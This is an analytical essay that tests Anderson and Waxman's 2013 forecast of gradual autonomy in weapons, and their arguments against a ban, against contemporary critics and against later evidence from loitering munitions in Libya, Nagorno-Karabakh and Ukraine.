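# Anderson and Waxman's 2013 forecast of gradual weapon autonomy and their case against a ban

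## What the 2013 essay predicted about weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets with no further human action. In April 2013 two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, published *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay of about thirty pages for the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. They predicted that such weapons would arrive gradually, and argued that the existing law of armed conflict could govern them and that a treaty banning them in advance would not work. Anderson taught international law at American University in Washington. Waxman taught at Columbia and had held senior posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.

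The forecast slightly predates the public dispute over "killer robots". Anderson and Waxman posted a draft of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) in April 2012, and the journal Policy Review published the article that December. In between, on 19 November, Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic released *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued its own policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Anderson, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the two approaches "strongly incompatible, indeed opposite". For the 2013 Hoover essay, he and Waxman expanded the Policy Review article, adopted the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and argued at length against the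 ban campaign.

### What counted as an autonomous weapon

By that definition, some autonomous weapons already existed in 2013. Anderson and Waxman named three anti-missile systems, the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. A crew activates the system and can override it, but the system can find and engage an incoming missile by itself, because people decide too slowly to handle several fast missiles at once. They described a South Korean sentry robot for the border with the North as "reportedly close at hand". A footnote in their 2012 draft specified that South Korea had deployed the robot, but only to alert human operators, who decided whether to fire.

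Writers on the subject often classify weapons by the human's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" can only veto an attack that the machine has begun.

Anderson and Waxman also separated automation from autonomy. For them, an automated system carries out pre-programmed actions in a controlled setting, while an autonomous robot generates its own actions to suit a changing and unpredictable one. This distinction fits poorly with the Pentagon's definition, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further orders. Phalanx meets that definition, but it runs a set routine against one kind of object, which looks like automation. Human Rights Watch took the latter view in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) and excluded Phalanx and Iron Dome from its proposed ban. Anderson and Waxman's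 claims about "genuine" autonomy therefore depend a good deal on which meaning they have in mind.

### The Pentagon's rules of November 2012

The Department of Defense's directive required every such weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department did not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator supervising a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard.

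The detailed rules depended on who selected the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacked only targets that a human operator had selected, and it could use lethal force after ordinary approval. The category was broad, since such a weapon could track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself through the last stretch (terminal guidance). If an unmanned craft lost its radio link, it was not allowed to select new targets.

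Human-supervised autonomous weapons could defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but could not select people as targets. Otherwise, autonomous weapons could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, and only against equipment. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve anything outside these limits, once before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive that review's requirements, except for the legal check.

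Contemporaries disagreed about what the directive amounted to. Human Rights Watch called it in effect a moratorium with waivers. Mark Gubrud, who campaigned for a ban, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that at first glance it was a "stony rejection" of the campaigners' demand. Gubrud's reading seems closer to the text, which specifies who must approve a lethal autonomous weapon but does not ban any such weapon outright. The department kept these rules until January 2023, when it replaced them with a new directive of the same title.

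### The scout robot

Anderson and Waxman illustrated gradual change with a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry or peacekeepers in a town. They imagined successive versions, each leaving the human less to do. The last column below shows how the 2012 directive applies to each version.

| Version | What the robot does | What the human does | Under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Looks for certain enemy weapon signatures and reports them | Decides whether to fire | Semi-autonomous, ordinary approval |
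| Veto | Begins the attack | May override it | Supervised but roving and aimed at people, so senior approval |
| Threshold | Targets and fires, but asks first if it expects civilian harm above a set level | Rules on the cases the robot refers | Autonomous and lethal, so senior approval |

The human could be far from the battlefield at every stage, connected by radio.

The 2012 draft of this passage stopped at the veto. The 2013 essay added the threshold version, which is a strange next step because the robot has to estimate civilian harm to determine whether to ask. Elsewhere in the essay, Anderson and Waxman conceded that engineers were "a long way off" from machines that could weigh such harm in places full of civilians, which is where this scout works. They also recognized that an operator with a veto may have neither the time nor the information for a "meaningful counter-decision", in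 which case a weapon that everyone believes is supervised is autonomous in practice.

### Six claims, and what would count against them

Anderson and Waxman did not number their predictions. Pulled out of the essay, the ones about the battlefield come to six.

1. Autonomy arrives "one small automated step at a time", "slowly and indistinctly eroding the role of the human", with no clear break between human and machine control. A military that went straight from remotely piloted aircraft to machines hunting on their own would count against this. So would a dividing line that different governments could apply to real weapons and get the same answers. The first half is close to unfalsifiable, since almost any technology looks gradual to someone who examines enough prototypes. The second half is a proper claim: hand several defence ministries the same list of weapons and see whether they sort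 it alike.

2. Speed and vulnerable radio links push the human out. Aircraft will manoeuvre and fight faster than a person can direct them, and an enemy can jam or hack the link to a remote operator, so one answer is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming. (In the 2012 draft this "will be" a response; by 2013 it "might be".) The claim would suffer if armies met jamming mostly with better links, or if they adopted autonomy mainly for some other reason, such as money. A Wall Street Journal article, *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon* (2013), held that budget cuts were making robotic autonomy "almost fiscally inevitable". There is also a halfway case. A drone that loses its link and still completes an attack on a target its operator chose shows jamming driving automation, but a human has still selected the target.

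3. Genuine autonomy "will probably remain rare for the foreseeable future". Routine, large-scale use of weapons that choose their own targets would refute this, except that Anderson and Waxman put no number on "rare" and no date on "foreseeable". The trouble over definitions bites here as well. Automatic missile defences had long been in service on American warships, so by the Pentagon's definition the claim was shaky on the day it appeared, while by the stricter test of adapting to unpredictable surroundings it could stay true for a very long time. The fairest way to score it is probably to leave missile defence out and ask how common target-selecting weapons have become everywhere else.

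4. Early systems fight other machines, or work where few civilians are present, as in an attack on a submerged submarine. This was partly a description of 2013, given the missile defences already in use. It would fail as a forecast if the first wave of new autonomous weapons included many that hunted people, or vehicles in populated areas. The wording leaves room for exceptions ("many" systems, "initially"), and some of the essay's own illustrations strain against it. Besides the scout in the town, Anderson and Waxman imagined tiny robots with face and voice recognition at the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, which designers might later arm and then allow to act alone.

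5. "Legally and ethically responsible states" begin with hard rules. The weapon may not fire, or must ask a human, if it detects any person within a set radius of the target. A rule like that spares the programmer from having to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The counter-evidence would be a law-abiding state whose first autonomous weapons had no such cut-off, or relied on the machine's own weighing of harm. Outsiders would struggle to find it, because governments keep this kind of programming secret, as Anderson and Waxman themselves expected. The word "responsible" is a further escape hatch: a defender of the claim can always strike the offending state off the list.

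6. Someone, "maybe in China, maybe in Russia, or someplace else", will likely build, deploy and sell an unlawful autonomous weapon for fighting in cities. It fires at whatever is shooting and is "probably hostile", and it may have no means of taking nearby civilians into account. The 2012 draft had a milder machine, whose target was "positively identified as hostile", and did not mention a city. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", they wrote; the lawful kind is what takes the engineering. They also expected increasingly automated weapons to spread to "unsophisticated powers and possibly non-state actors". If rich militaries still had these weapons to themselves many years on, the prediction of spread would look wrong. The prediction of an unlawful weapon can come true but can hardly fail, since without a deadline its absence only ever means "not yet".

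The lack of a deadline is a problem throughout Anderson and Waxman's forecast. They wrote that people would hand tasks to machines "over successive decades", that the unlawful weapon would come in the "not-distant future", and that significant deployment of highly autonomous systems "may be far off". They came closest to a date in their reply to the ban campaign, *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique* (2012), which said that full autonomy was likely to be possible "a few decades from now" and already existed in some very limited forms. They also called the arrival of autonomous weapons inevitable, but no one can check that prediction without a date.

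The text of the essay also does not discuss loitering munitions, the expendable armed drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target found by an operator or by their own sensors. Its examples are jet fighters, warships, missile defences and ground robots, so a reader using it to predict where autonomy would appear first would have looked to expensive weapons. A footnote sets aside cruise missiles programmed to fly to fixed coordinates, along with their "updated UAV cousins". The 2012 draft came closer, as its opening examples included a drone that would "independently rove and hunt prey", but the 2013 version opens with missile defences instead.

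### What others expected at the time

Anderson and Waxman cited a sceptic, Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who published "Killer Drones Are Science Fiction" in the Wall Street Journal in February 2012. By their summary, he thought humans were unlikely to be removed from military targeting for the foreseeable future. Dahm had led a major 2010 study of the technology national defence would need in the coming decades. According to ASU News' *Advances in robotic weapons systems give rise to complex issues*, he argued that keeping people in the critical decisions made the most sense even on strictly technological grounds.

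Dahm's forecast is closer to the essay than the headline suggests. Anderson and Waxman knew of no plans to take the human out of the firing decision on American drones, and they too thought real autonomy would stay rare. They differed from Dahm in expecting weapons to become gradually more autonomous. Dahm's forecast is also easier to disprove. It would be wrong if even a few armies regularly let machines choose whom or what to attack, while the essay's forecast that autonomy would stay rare could easily still be right.

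The two sides of the ban debate largely agreed on timing. Human Rights Watch stated that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist" and reported that many experts expected them in "20 to 30 years", with some expecting them sooner. That puts them between 2032 and 2042, which is about what "a few decades" means. The two sides disagreed about how the change would happen. Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's arms work, wanted governments to act before such robots "show up in national arsenals", which assumes that somebody will be able to tell when they have. Anderson and Waxman thought autonomy would increase gradually, with no identifiable moment of arrival, and much of their case against a treaty rests on that prediction.

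Wendell Wallach made a shorter-range forecast in *Terminating the Terminator*, published in January 2013. Wallach wrote that nobody expected autonomous weapons capable of precision targeting within five years, or by early 2018, but that some country was likely to deploy crude ones, which would give the American defence industry its justification for building better ones. Anderson and Waxman's sixth claim is nearly the same, but Wallach drew the opposite lesson and wanted an international principle against machines making decisions that harm humans.

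## The legal and moral case against a ban, and the replies to it

Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would apparently be unable to obey the law of armed conflict. If that were true of all such weapons, they would already be illegal and a treaty would only confirm it. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, thought the organisation had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. He wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops.

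### The legal argument

Anderson and Waxman first argue that autonomy alone does not make a weapon illegal, and then turn to how the weapon is used. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim it at a specific target and it is as likely to hit civilians as combatants. (The rule is in Article 51(4) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions; the essay misnumbers it as Article 54.) An autonomous weapon can pass this test if it has reliable enough information about its targets. A weapon is also unlawful if by its nature it causes combatants unnecessary suffering. A warhead full of glass would do so because X-rays do not show the fragments. This rule concerns the wound, which is the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

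The remaining law governs how armies use their weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. How both rules apply depends heavily on the setting, so Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances".

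A legal reviewer could approve an autonomous weapon for use at sea but forbid it in a town. Suppose the weapon attacks anything that matches the stored signature of an enemy weapon and cannot recognise civilians. When it hunts submarines underwater, it may hit the wrong vessel, but there are few if any civilians to mistake for the enemy, so there is almost no civilian harm to weigh against the military gain. In a crowded town, a ground robot with the same software might use rifle fire as the signature. The man firing may be a shopkeeper defending his door, with a family sheltering behind him, and the robot cannot tell. Even if it could, it would have to weigh the harm to the family against the value of silencing one rifle, and military lawyers have no agreed formula for that comparison.

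Schmitt gives the example of Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War. They were very inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Firing them at cities was unlawful because they could not reliably hit the military targets there.

This argument refutes the claim that autonomy is illegal in itself. It is much weaker against a treaty, since governments write treaties largely to forbid things that existing law allows. It also depends on people using the undersea machine only undersea. Anderson and Waxman acknowledged this in their next paper, *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), written with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. The three expected gradual improvements to bring such weapons into more places where civilians are present.

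### Four objections to autonomy

Many supporters of a ban hold that no machine will ever judge distinction and proportionality well enough. Anderson and Waxman call this an unfounded forecast about technology, since research on machine decision-making was then only a couple of decades old. They add that human conduct is a low standard, because soldiers also kill out of fear, panic and revenge. Schmitt gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 because they believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

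Critics need not claim, however, that software will never reproduce a commander's judgement. Frank Sauer, a German arms-control scholar who favours a ban, doubted only that it could do so in the foreseeable future. If it cannot, Sauer (2016) argued in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, the hope of more humane warfare is lost too. Anderson and Waxman also thought engineers were a long way from such software, so the two sides mostly disagreed about who carries the burden of proof in the meantime.

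Human Rights Watch also valued soldiers' emotions. Compassion can hold a soldier back, and a dictator whose troops are robots need not fear that they will turn on him. Anderson and colleagues replied that much of the law exists to restrain what soldiers do when they are frightened or angry. That is a fair answer about the battlefield, but it doesn't address the concern about dictators. It also doesn't answer critics whose argument the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). They argued that a human soldier may spare an enemy who looks about to give up, even though the law would still permit the shot. A robot that followed the law perfectly could therefore kill people whom a merciful soldier would have let live.

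Other critics would object even to a machine that judged well. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in April 2013 that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that it is wrong to entrust targeting decisions to machines. As Sauer explains the objection, an algorithm is not responsible for what it does in any meaningful ethical sense, so letting it decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity.

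Anderson and Waxman say that one either accepts this principle or does not. They expect that people who are used to driverless cars and robot surgeons will want the same technology in weapons, and may come to think it immoral to withhold it. This prediction about public opinion does not answer the objection. The comparison is also loose, because an autonomous weapon, unlike a driverless car, is usually working as intended when it kills somebody.

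Their argument is stronger when they consider the principle's consequences. If machines clearly killed fewer civilians, anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to accept the extra deaths. In a later handbook chapter, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), Anderson and Waxman concede that a machine's decision to kill raises a "genuine moral concern", but hold that saving lives must at some point outweigh dignity. They could not say how many lives, since by their own account no existing weapon could assess whether a person was a civilian.

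The third objection is that if a robot does something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it is unclear who should stand trial. Heyns feared that no adequate system of legal accountability was possible, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow had asked whether the blame could fall on the programmer. Horowitz explains that the programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may have had no reasonable way to predict what the robot would do.

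Anderson and Waxman see criminal trials as only one of many ways to enforce the law. They grant that holding individuals to account is important, but think the law protects people most when it binds each side as a whole, through its planning and rules of engagement. They would not give up a real reduction in harm just to guarantee that someone can be put on trial. Anderson (2016) went further in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, writing that every large military already divides its work among specialists who have never met, which splits up responsibility with or without robots.

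Horowitz describes a 2003 incident in which an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft and nobody was personally accountable for the malfunction. This supports Anderson's point that the accountability gap is older than full autonomy, but it also looks like just what the critics fear. Horowitz suggests making commanders answer for their robots as they do for their troops. This could be unfair to a commander whose machine malfunctions, but it would give commanders a strong reason not to use a machine they did not trust.

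Finally, critics say that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, because leaders risk fewer of their own soldiers and can promise fewer civilian deaths. Anderson and Waxman find this objection morally backwards. They argue that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to deter politicians treats those people as hostages, and that the same objection would apply to drones and high-altitude bombing. They add that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities.

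Sauer raises a different danger, which the point about hostages does not address. Small or stealthy autonomous craft could make a surprise attack more tempting and could seem to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. Opposing systems could also react to each other faster than people can follow, as trading algorithms have done on stock markets, and turn a crisis into a war that no leader chose. The 2013 essay lists unpredicted interactions between systems as a risk but does not connect them with the outbreak of war. The 2017 chapter answers only three objections, and Sauer's is not among them.

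### Why they expected a treaty to fail

Anderson and Waxman make three predictions about a treaty. The states most likely to develop and use autonomous weapons will not accept limits on them. States that are willing to negotiate will find a shared definition "unattainable", because the human role shrinks gradually. If they do agree, some parties will cheat, which is easier when the same technology has civilian uses. Anderson and Waxman made much the same case in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* against Heyns's milder proposal, a moratorium until states agreed on rules.

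Only the prediction about definitions depends on gradual change. Any treaty on a useful weapon faces reluctant powers and cheating, and some treaties survive both. Anderson and Waxman themselves say that the ban on poison gas was considerably effective through the twentieth century.

But a ban on autonomous weapons would be unusually easy to cheat on. Anderson and colleagues point out that engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to do without one, and that an observer could hardly tell the two versions apart. Sauer concedes that full autonomy may require only flipping a software switch, and that in 2016 only a few arms-control experts were working on how to verify a ban. The ease of cheating seems to be the best argument against a treaty, and it would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition.

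Anderson and Waxman also argue in the essay that a ban would lead to avoidable deaths. Autonomous weapons might eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than the alternatives do, and if states prohibit even research, nobody will find out whether they can. In *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, a shorter version for the general public published in The New Republic, they add that states that obeyed a ban would lose the chance to develop autonomous defences against states that did not.

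The benefits lost to a ban would depend on what it covers. Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit development as well as use, and to review components that could lead to full autonomy, so the worry about lost research is reasonable. But many of the gains hoped for in the essay come from better sensors and guidance, which a weapon can have while a person still chooses the target. Anderson and colleagues give an example that supports this. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft were too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns. NATO asked for American Predator drones, which sped up targeting while human operators still decided when to fire.

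### Does gradual change make a ban impossible?

Law often draws a line across something that varies by degrees, as with speed limits and the age of adulthood. In weapons law, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the essay's example of a regulatory treaty, banned some munitions weighing less than 400 grams. There is no great moral difference between 399 grams and 401, but states needed a number and chose one. Anderson and Waxman want to rely on the rule of proportionality, which has no number. It depends on the word "excessive", and they accept that lawyers can apply it with confidence only in gross cases.

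Anderson and Waxman's own plan also needs a definition. They want special scrutiny for weapons that select and engage targets autonomously, and a reviewer cannot give it without deciding which weapons those are. They could answer, correctly, that a defence ministry can set its own threshold without its rivals' consent. But then the obstacle to a ban is distrust between states, which would exist even if autonomy arrived all at once. An operator's attention is also much harder to check than a shell's weight. Gradual change therefore makes a ban harder to draft and much harder to police, but the argument doesn't support calling a ban "unattainable".

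A treaty could instead regulate what people must do. Late in 2013 a British campaign group, also called Article 36, proposed that every attack should be under "meaningful human control". In Sauer's account, this means that the operator knows enough about the target, has enough control over the weapon, can assess its effects and has time to think. Pressing a button whenever a prompt appears on a screen would not count. Sauer regards such a requirement and a ban on autonomous weapons as two aspects of the same rule. He also mentions weaker limits, such as allowing autonomous attacks only on equipment. Even that limit would need careful drafting because, as Anderson and colleagues noted, some equipment, such as a tank, has people inside.

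Anderson argues that autonomy is not a property of a machine, because every weapon works together with the humans who design, program and use it. Autonomy also varies by function. For example, a system might act alone against missiles but not against people, or in clear weather but not in rain. This is a good reason to doubt any ban on a class of machine, but Anderson also unintentionally strengthens the case for a rule about the people who design, program and use weapons.

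Anderson rejects that conclusion because he thinks a requirement of human control either repeats existing law or contradicts it. Anderson and Waxman see a contradiction because legality under the law of armed conflict depends on how conduct affects people, so the law should be neutral between a human and a machine and favor whichever does less harm. They also expect governments to agree on the term "meaningful" human control because each can interpret "meaningful" as it likes.

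The complaint about vagueness is strong. The claim about effects is weaker, because of a rule they themselves had discussed in 2014. Attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and the law judges a commander on the information available at the time. That rule aims to reduce harm by governing how people decide, and a duty of human control would do the same.

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations, see gradual change as a danger in itself. When militaries develop and use a weapon, they also settle what counts as normal, which can alter the accepted limits on force without any change in the law. Bode and Huelss (2017) compare this with the Second World War, when unrestricted submarine warfare undermined rules that states had agreed. The theory comes from *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss 2018),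 which criticises scholars for paying more attention to how states debate norms than to how practice creates them. Their later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, finds the process already under way in air defence, where decades of automation have shaped what people accept as meaningful human control. States in the diplomatic talks have ignored this standard or endorsed it without examining what it contains, according to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*.

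Anderson writes that in fast missile-defence systems the human supervisor's role is more "decorative than real", yet nobody seriously disputes that the systems are lawful. He means this as reassurance, but Bode and Huelss would see it as a lowered standard that everyone has stopped noticing. Missile defence is a mild case because the targets are missiles, and acceptance there does not prove that people would accept the same supervision of attacks on human beings. But Anderson and Waxman want norms to develop from what leading militaries do, and they say little about what would keep those norms from weakening.

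### Reviews and shared practice instead of a treaty

Anderson and Waxman's 2013 alternative to a ban starts within national governments. They want lawyers to begin a weapon's Article 36 review while engineers are still designing it, because a ministry that has already spent heavily will look for reasons to approve. Such reviews can block a weapon, as when Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. Anderson and Waxman argue that the United States should then publish its principles and explain how it tests and reviews weapons. It may have to keep the results secret, but it should share them with allies where it can. They admit that this goes against the instincts of defence officials.

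Internationally, Anderson and Waxman wanted expert guidance like the Tallinn Manual, in which lawyers commissioned by a NATO cyber-defence centre set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Campaign groups and the Red Cross would press states to be open about their reviews. Eventually the shared standards might become the basis for export controls.

This plan is easier to start than a treaty because no government has to sign it. But it has the weakness Anderson and Waxman find in treaties, since good practice among America's allies does not bind the government they expect to sell an unlawful weapon. They reply that shared norms make such a sale more damaging politically and diplomatically, but a treaty would do that too. The plan's legal basis is also weaker than they suggest. The United States has not joined Protocol I, though they write that it "very likely" accepts the relevant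 provisions as binding custom. A year later Anderson and colleagues were more careful, noting that neither the United States nor Israel appeared to have stated an official view on whether each part of Article 36 was customary law, although both had long run formal reviews.

### What changed in the later papers

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called plans for a treaty to prohibit or merely regulate autonomous weapons "misguided". In a 2014 paper with Reisner, they said that some international instrument is "probably needed eventually". At a minimum, it would confirm that existing law applies and requires reviews. It might also specify what commanders must know before using such a weapon, or require a kill switch or minimum sensor standards. National policies would form a second tier and guidance for industry and armed forces a third, and all three would develop in parallel.

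Anderson and colleagues also added to the legal test the rule against weapons with uncontrollable effects, such as a spreading virus. They argued that a machine whose choices are hard to predict does not break this rule, because the rule is about effects. They discussed precautions in attack in full and suspected that this might be the hardest rule for an autonomous weapon to satisfy where civilians are present. They acknowledged that people may be unable to understand why a system made a decision, even afterwards, but did not think this changed much, because soldiers already use equipment whose workings they do not understand.

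Anderson was more impatient when he wrote alone in 2016. He argued that cyber-weapons already existed, were spreading and could do far more damage than autonomous weapons, yet nobody was campaigning to "Ban Killer Apps". He guessed that many governments supported limits on autonomous weapons because they could not build any themselves and wanted to hold back the few that could. He called international discussions tied to a treaty process "by many years premature", because negotiators with no real weapons to examine could write only abstractions.

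In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman return to the 2014 position. They say good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss these weapons in Geneva. But they argue that the United States and its technologically advanced allies should first work out common standards in informal talks, where governments can change their minds more easily than in a negotiation.

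Anderson and Waxman became more open to a treaty but still wanted it to come last, which is hard to reconcile with their sense of urgency. In the 2013 essay they urged governments to act before designs and expectations hardened, and in the 2014 paper they described a "probably short-lived" chance to set rules before armies fielded these weapons in large numbers. Their main condition for writing a treaty is that states have already converged on standards through experience with real systems, and if Bode and Huelss are right, those standards may be low by then.

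## Drones and loitering munitions in use since 2013

When Anderson and Waxman wrote their essay, a drone that found its own targets had been on sale for about two decades. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew can launch it towards an area without knowing where the radars are, or whether there are any. It circles there for hours with its receiver on, and if it picks up a transmission of a kind stored in its memory, it dives on the source.

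The Harpy, which existed long before the essay, is fully autonomous against radars under the Pentagon's 2012 definition. It does not meet the essay's stricter test because it applies one fixed rule to one kind of signal.

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, described a weapon similar to the Harpy in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires a missile, which nobody controls after launch. After a certain distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz classes this missile as semi-autonomous. It differs from the Harpy mainly in that the pilot had a particular radar in mind, which investigators could not learn from the wreckage.

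### Two wars in 2020

The Harop, a later Israeli design, adds a camera and a radio link so that an operator can choose the target and call off the dive. It can also home in on radars, as the Harpy does. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and published footage of strikes. The war is good evidence that loitering munitions had become important, but it provides almost no evidence of whether people or software chose the targets. Video from a drone's own camera shows that the radio link was working, but not how the target was chosen.

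In Libya the dispute was over the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive that the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli began in March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. They said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which they called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

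The passage describes how the weapons were programmed. It gives no evidence that a Kargu-2 chose a target in any particular attack, and it doesn't report that one killed anybody. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon hit which convoy. The experts also wrote that the weapons "remotely engaged" their targets, which could mean an operator was involved. Newspapers still took the passage to describe a possible first, and The Independent's headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, is typical.

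*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (Al-Monitor, 2021) reports that Turkish military sources confirmed the Kargu-2 had been used several times in Libya. They said the drone had both manual and autonomous modes, but denied that it was allowed to use artificial intelligence to select targets. The Independent reported that the manufacturer, STM, had advertised the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements served the company's interests when it made them, so neither is strong evidence of what the drone can do.

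The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons that had reached the Tripoli side, but did not name a supplier. The listing drew far less attention, although the Harpy is a clearer example of a weapon that selects its own target.

### How terminal guidance works

The best public evidence since 2022 comes from Ukraine, where the most common weapon is a cheap first-person-view (FPV) drone that a pilot steers into the target by live video. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She found that most FPV missions failed.

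Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio within about 200 to 300 metres, where the pilot needs the video most. Hills, buildings and jamming by the pilot's own side can also cut the signal. Even a working link may have a delay of two or three seconds, which is too long for the pilot to hit a fast-moving truck.

Terminal guidance deals with all of these problems by having the drone do the last part of the pilot's job. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on. A small onboard computer then tracks the target from frame to frame in the video and corrects the drone's course until impact. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments. If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, a cruise-control mode holds height, speed and direction until the drone has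 flown through the jamming.

Jamming spread the technology because drones can lock on to a target before they come within a jammer's range. Bondar reports that software that once recognised targets from 300 metres could do so from about a kilometre in combat by the time of her report. That is well outside a 300-metre jamming bubble. The equipment is also cheap, and The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a camera and computer module for roughly $50 to $100.

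Armies had other ways to counter jamming besides terminal guidance. Horowitz mentions drones that trail kilometres of fibre-optic cable, which can be cut but not jammed, and American manufacturers tried radios that hop between frequencies. Terminal guidance was still uncommon in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly two million, or about one in 200.

### How many drones it takes to hit a target

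Bondar's interviewees put the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. If each drone independently hits with probability *p*, an army needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit. For a 90 percent chance of at least one hit, it needs the smallest *n* for which 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ 0.9.

| Type of attack | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
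|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10–20% | 5–10 | 11–22 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 4–7 |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 2 |

CSIS gives a similar figure for actual missions, with one or two drones needed per target instead of eight or nine. The chance of success rises seven- or eightfold from a manual rate of 10 percent, but may less than double for a very good pilot. CSIS's summary that strikes become "three to four times" more likely to succeed fits only the top of the range for manual control.

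These rates are estimates from soldiers and from manufacturers, who have a product to sell, and were not measured in a controlled trial. Several organisations agreed on the numbers, which makes them slightly more credible. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, which is false if one jammer defeats every drone sent at a tank. A hit does not always destroy the tank, because operators expect to hit it somewhere but not necessarily at its weakest point.

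Still, armies would want the gain even if it were half as large. Bondar also found that soldiers could learn to use such a drone in half an hour to a day, which helps Ukraine because it is short of soldiers.

### One small drone, from manual flight to machine selection

The essay's scout robot can be replaced with a real FPV drone. The hardware hardly changes between the versions below.

| Version | What the pilot does | What the drone does | Use by late 2026 | Autonomous under the 2012 definition? |
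|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual piloting | Flies it all the way | Sends video | Routine | No |
| Target lock | Chooses a target | Steers the final approach | Routine | No |
| Proposed targets | Accepts or rejects a suggestion | Recognises and marks possible targets | In use, scale unclear | No, if the pilot really chooses |
| Selection within an area | Sets the area and launches | Finds, chooses and attacks | A few reported cases | Yes |

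Cases in which software proposes the target are the hardest to judge. *Found and Struck*, by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda, quotes a soldier who was delighted that the software could spot a target a kilometre away and draw a square around it when the pilot might not see it. The pilot formally makes the choice but has little information beyond the square. Anderson and Waxman recognised this problem with vetoes, but here it arises a step earlier, when the pilot chooses the target.

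Autonomy has also developed in a different order from the one Anderson and Waxman expected. They thought humans would first give up the decision to fire but keep a veto. In Ukraine, pilots still choose the target but lose control of the drone after that, because a veto needs a radio link and the drones are designed to complete the attack without one. If machines then take over the choice of target as well, there may never be a stage at which a person supervises them.

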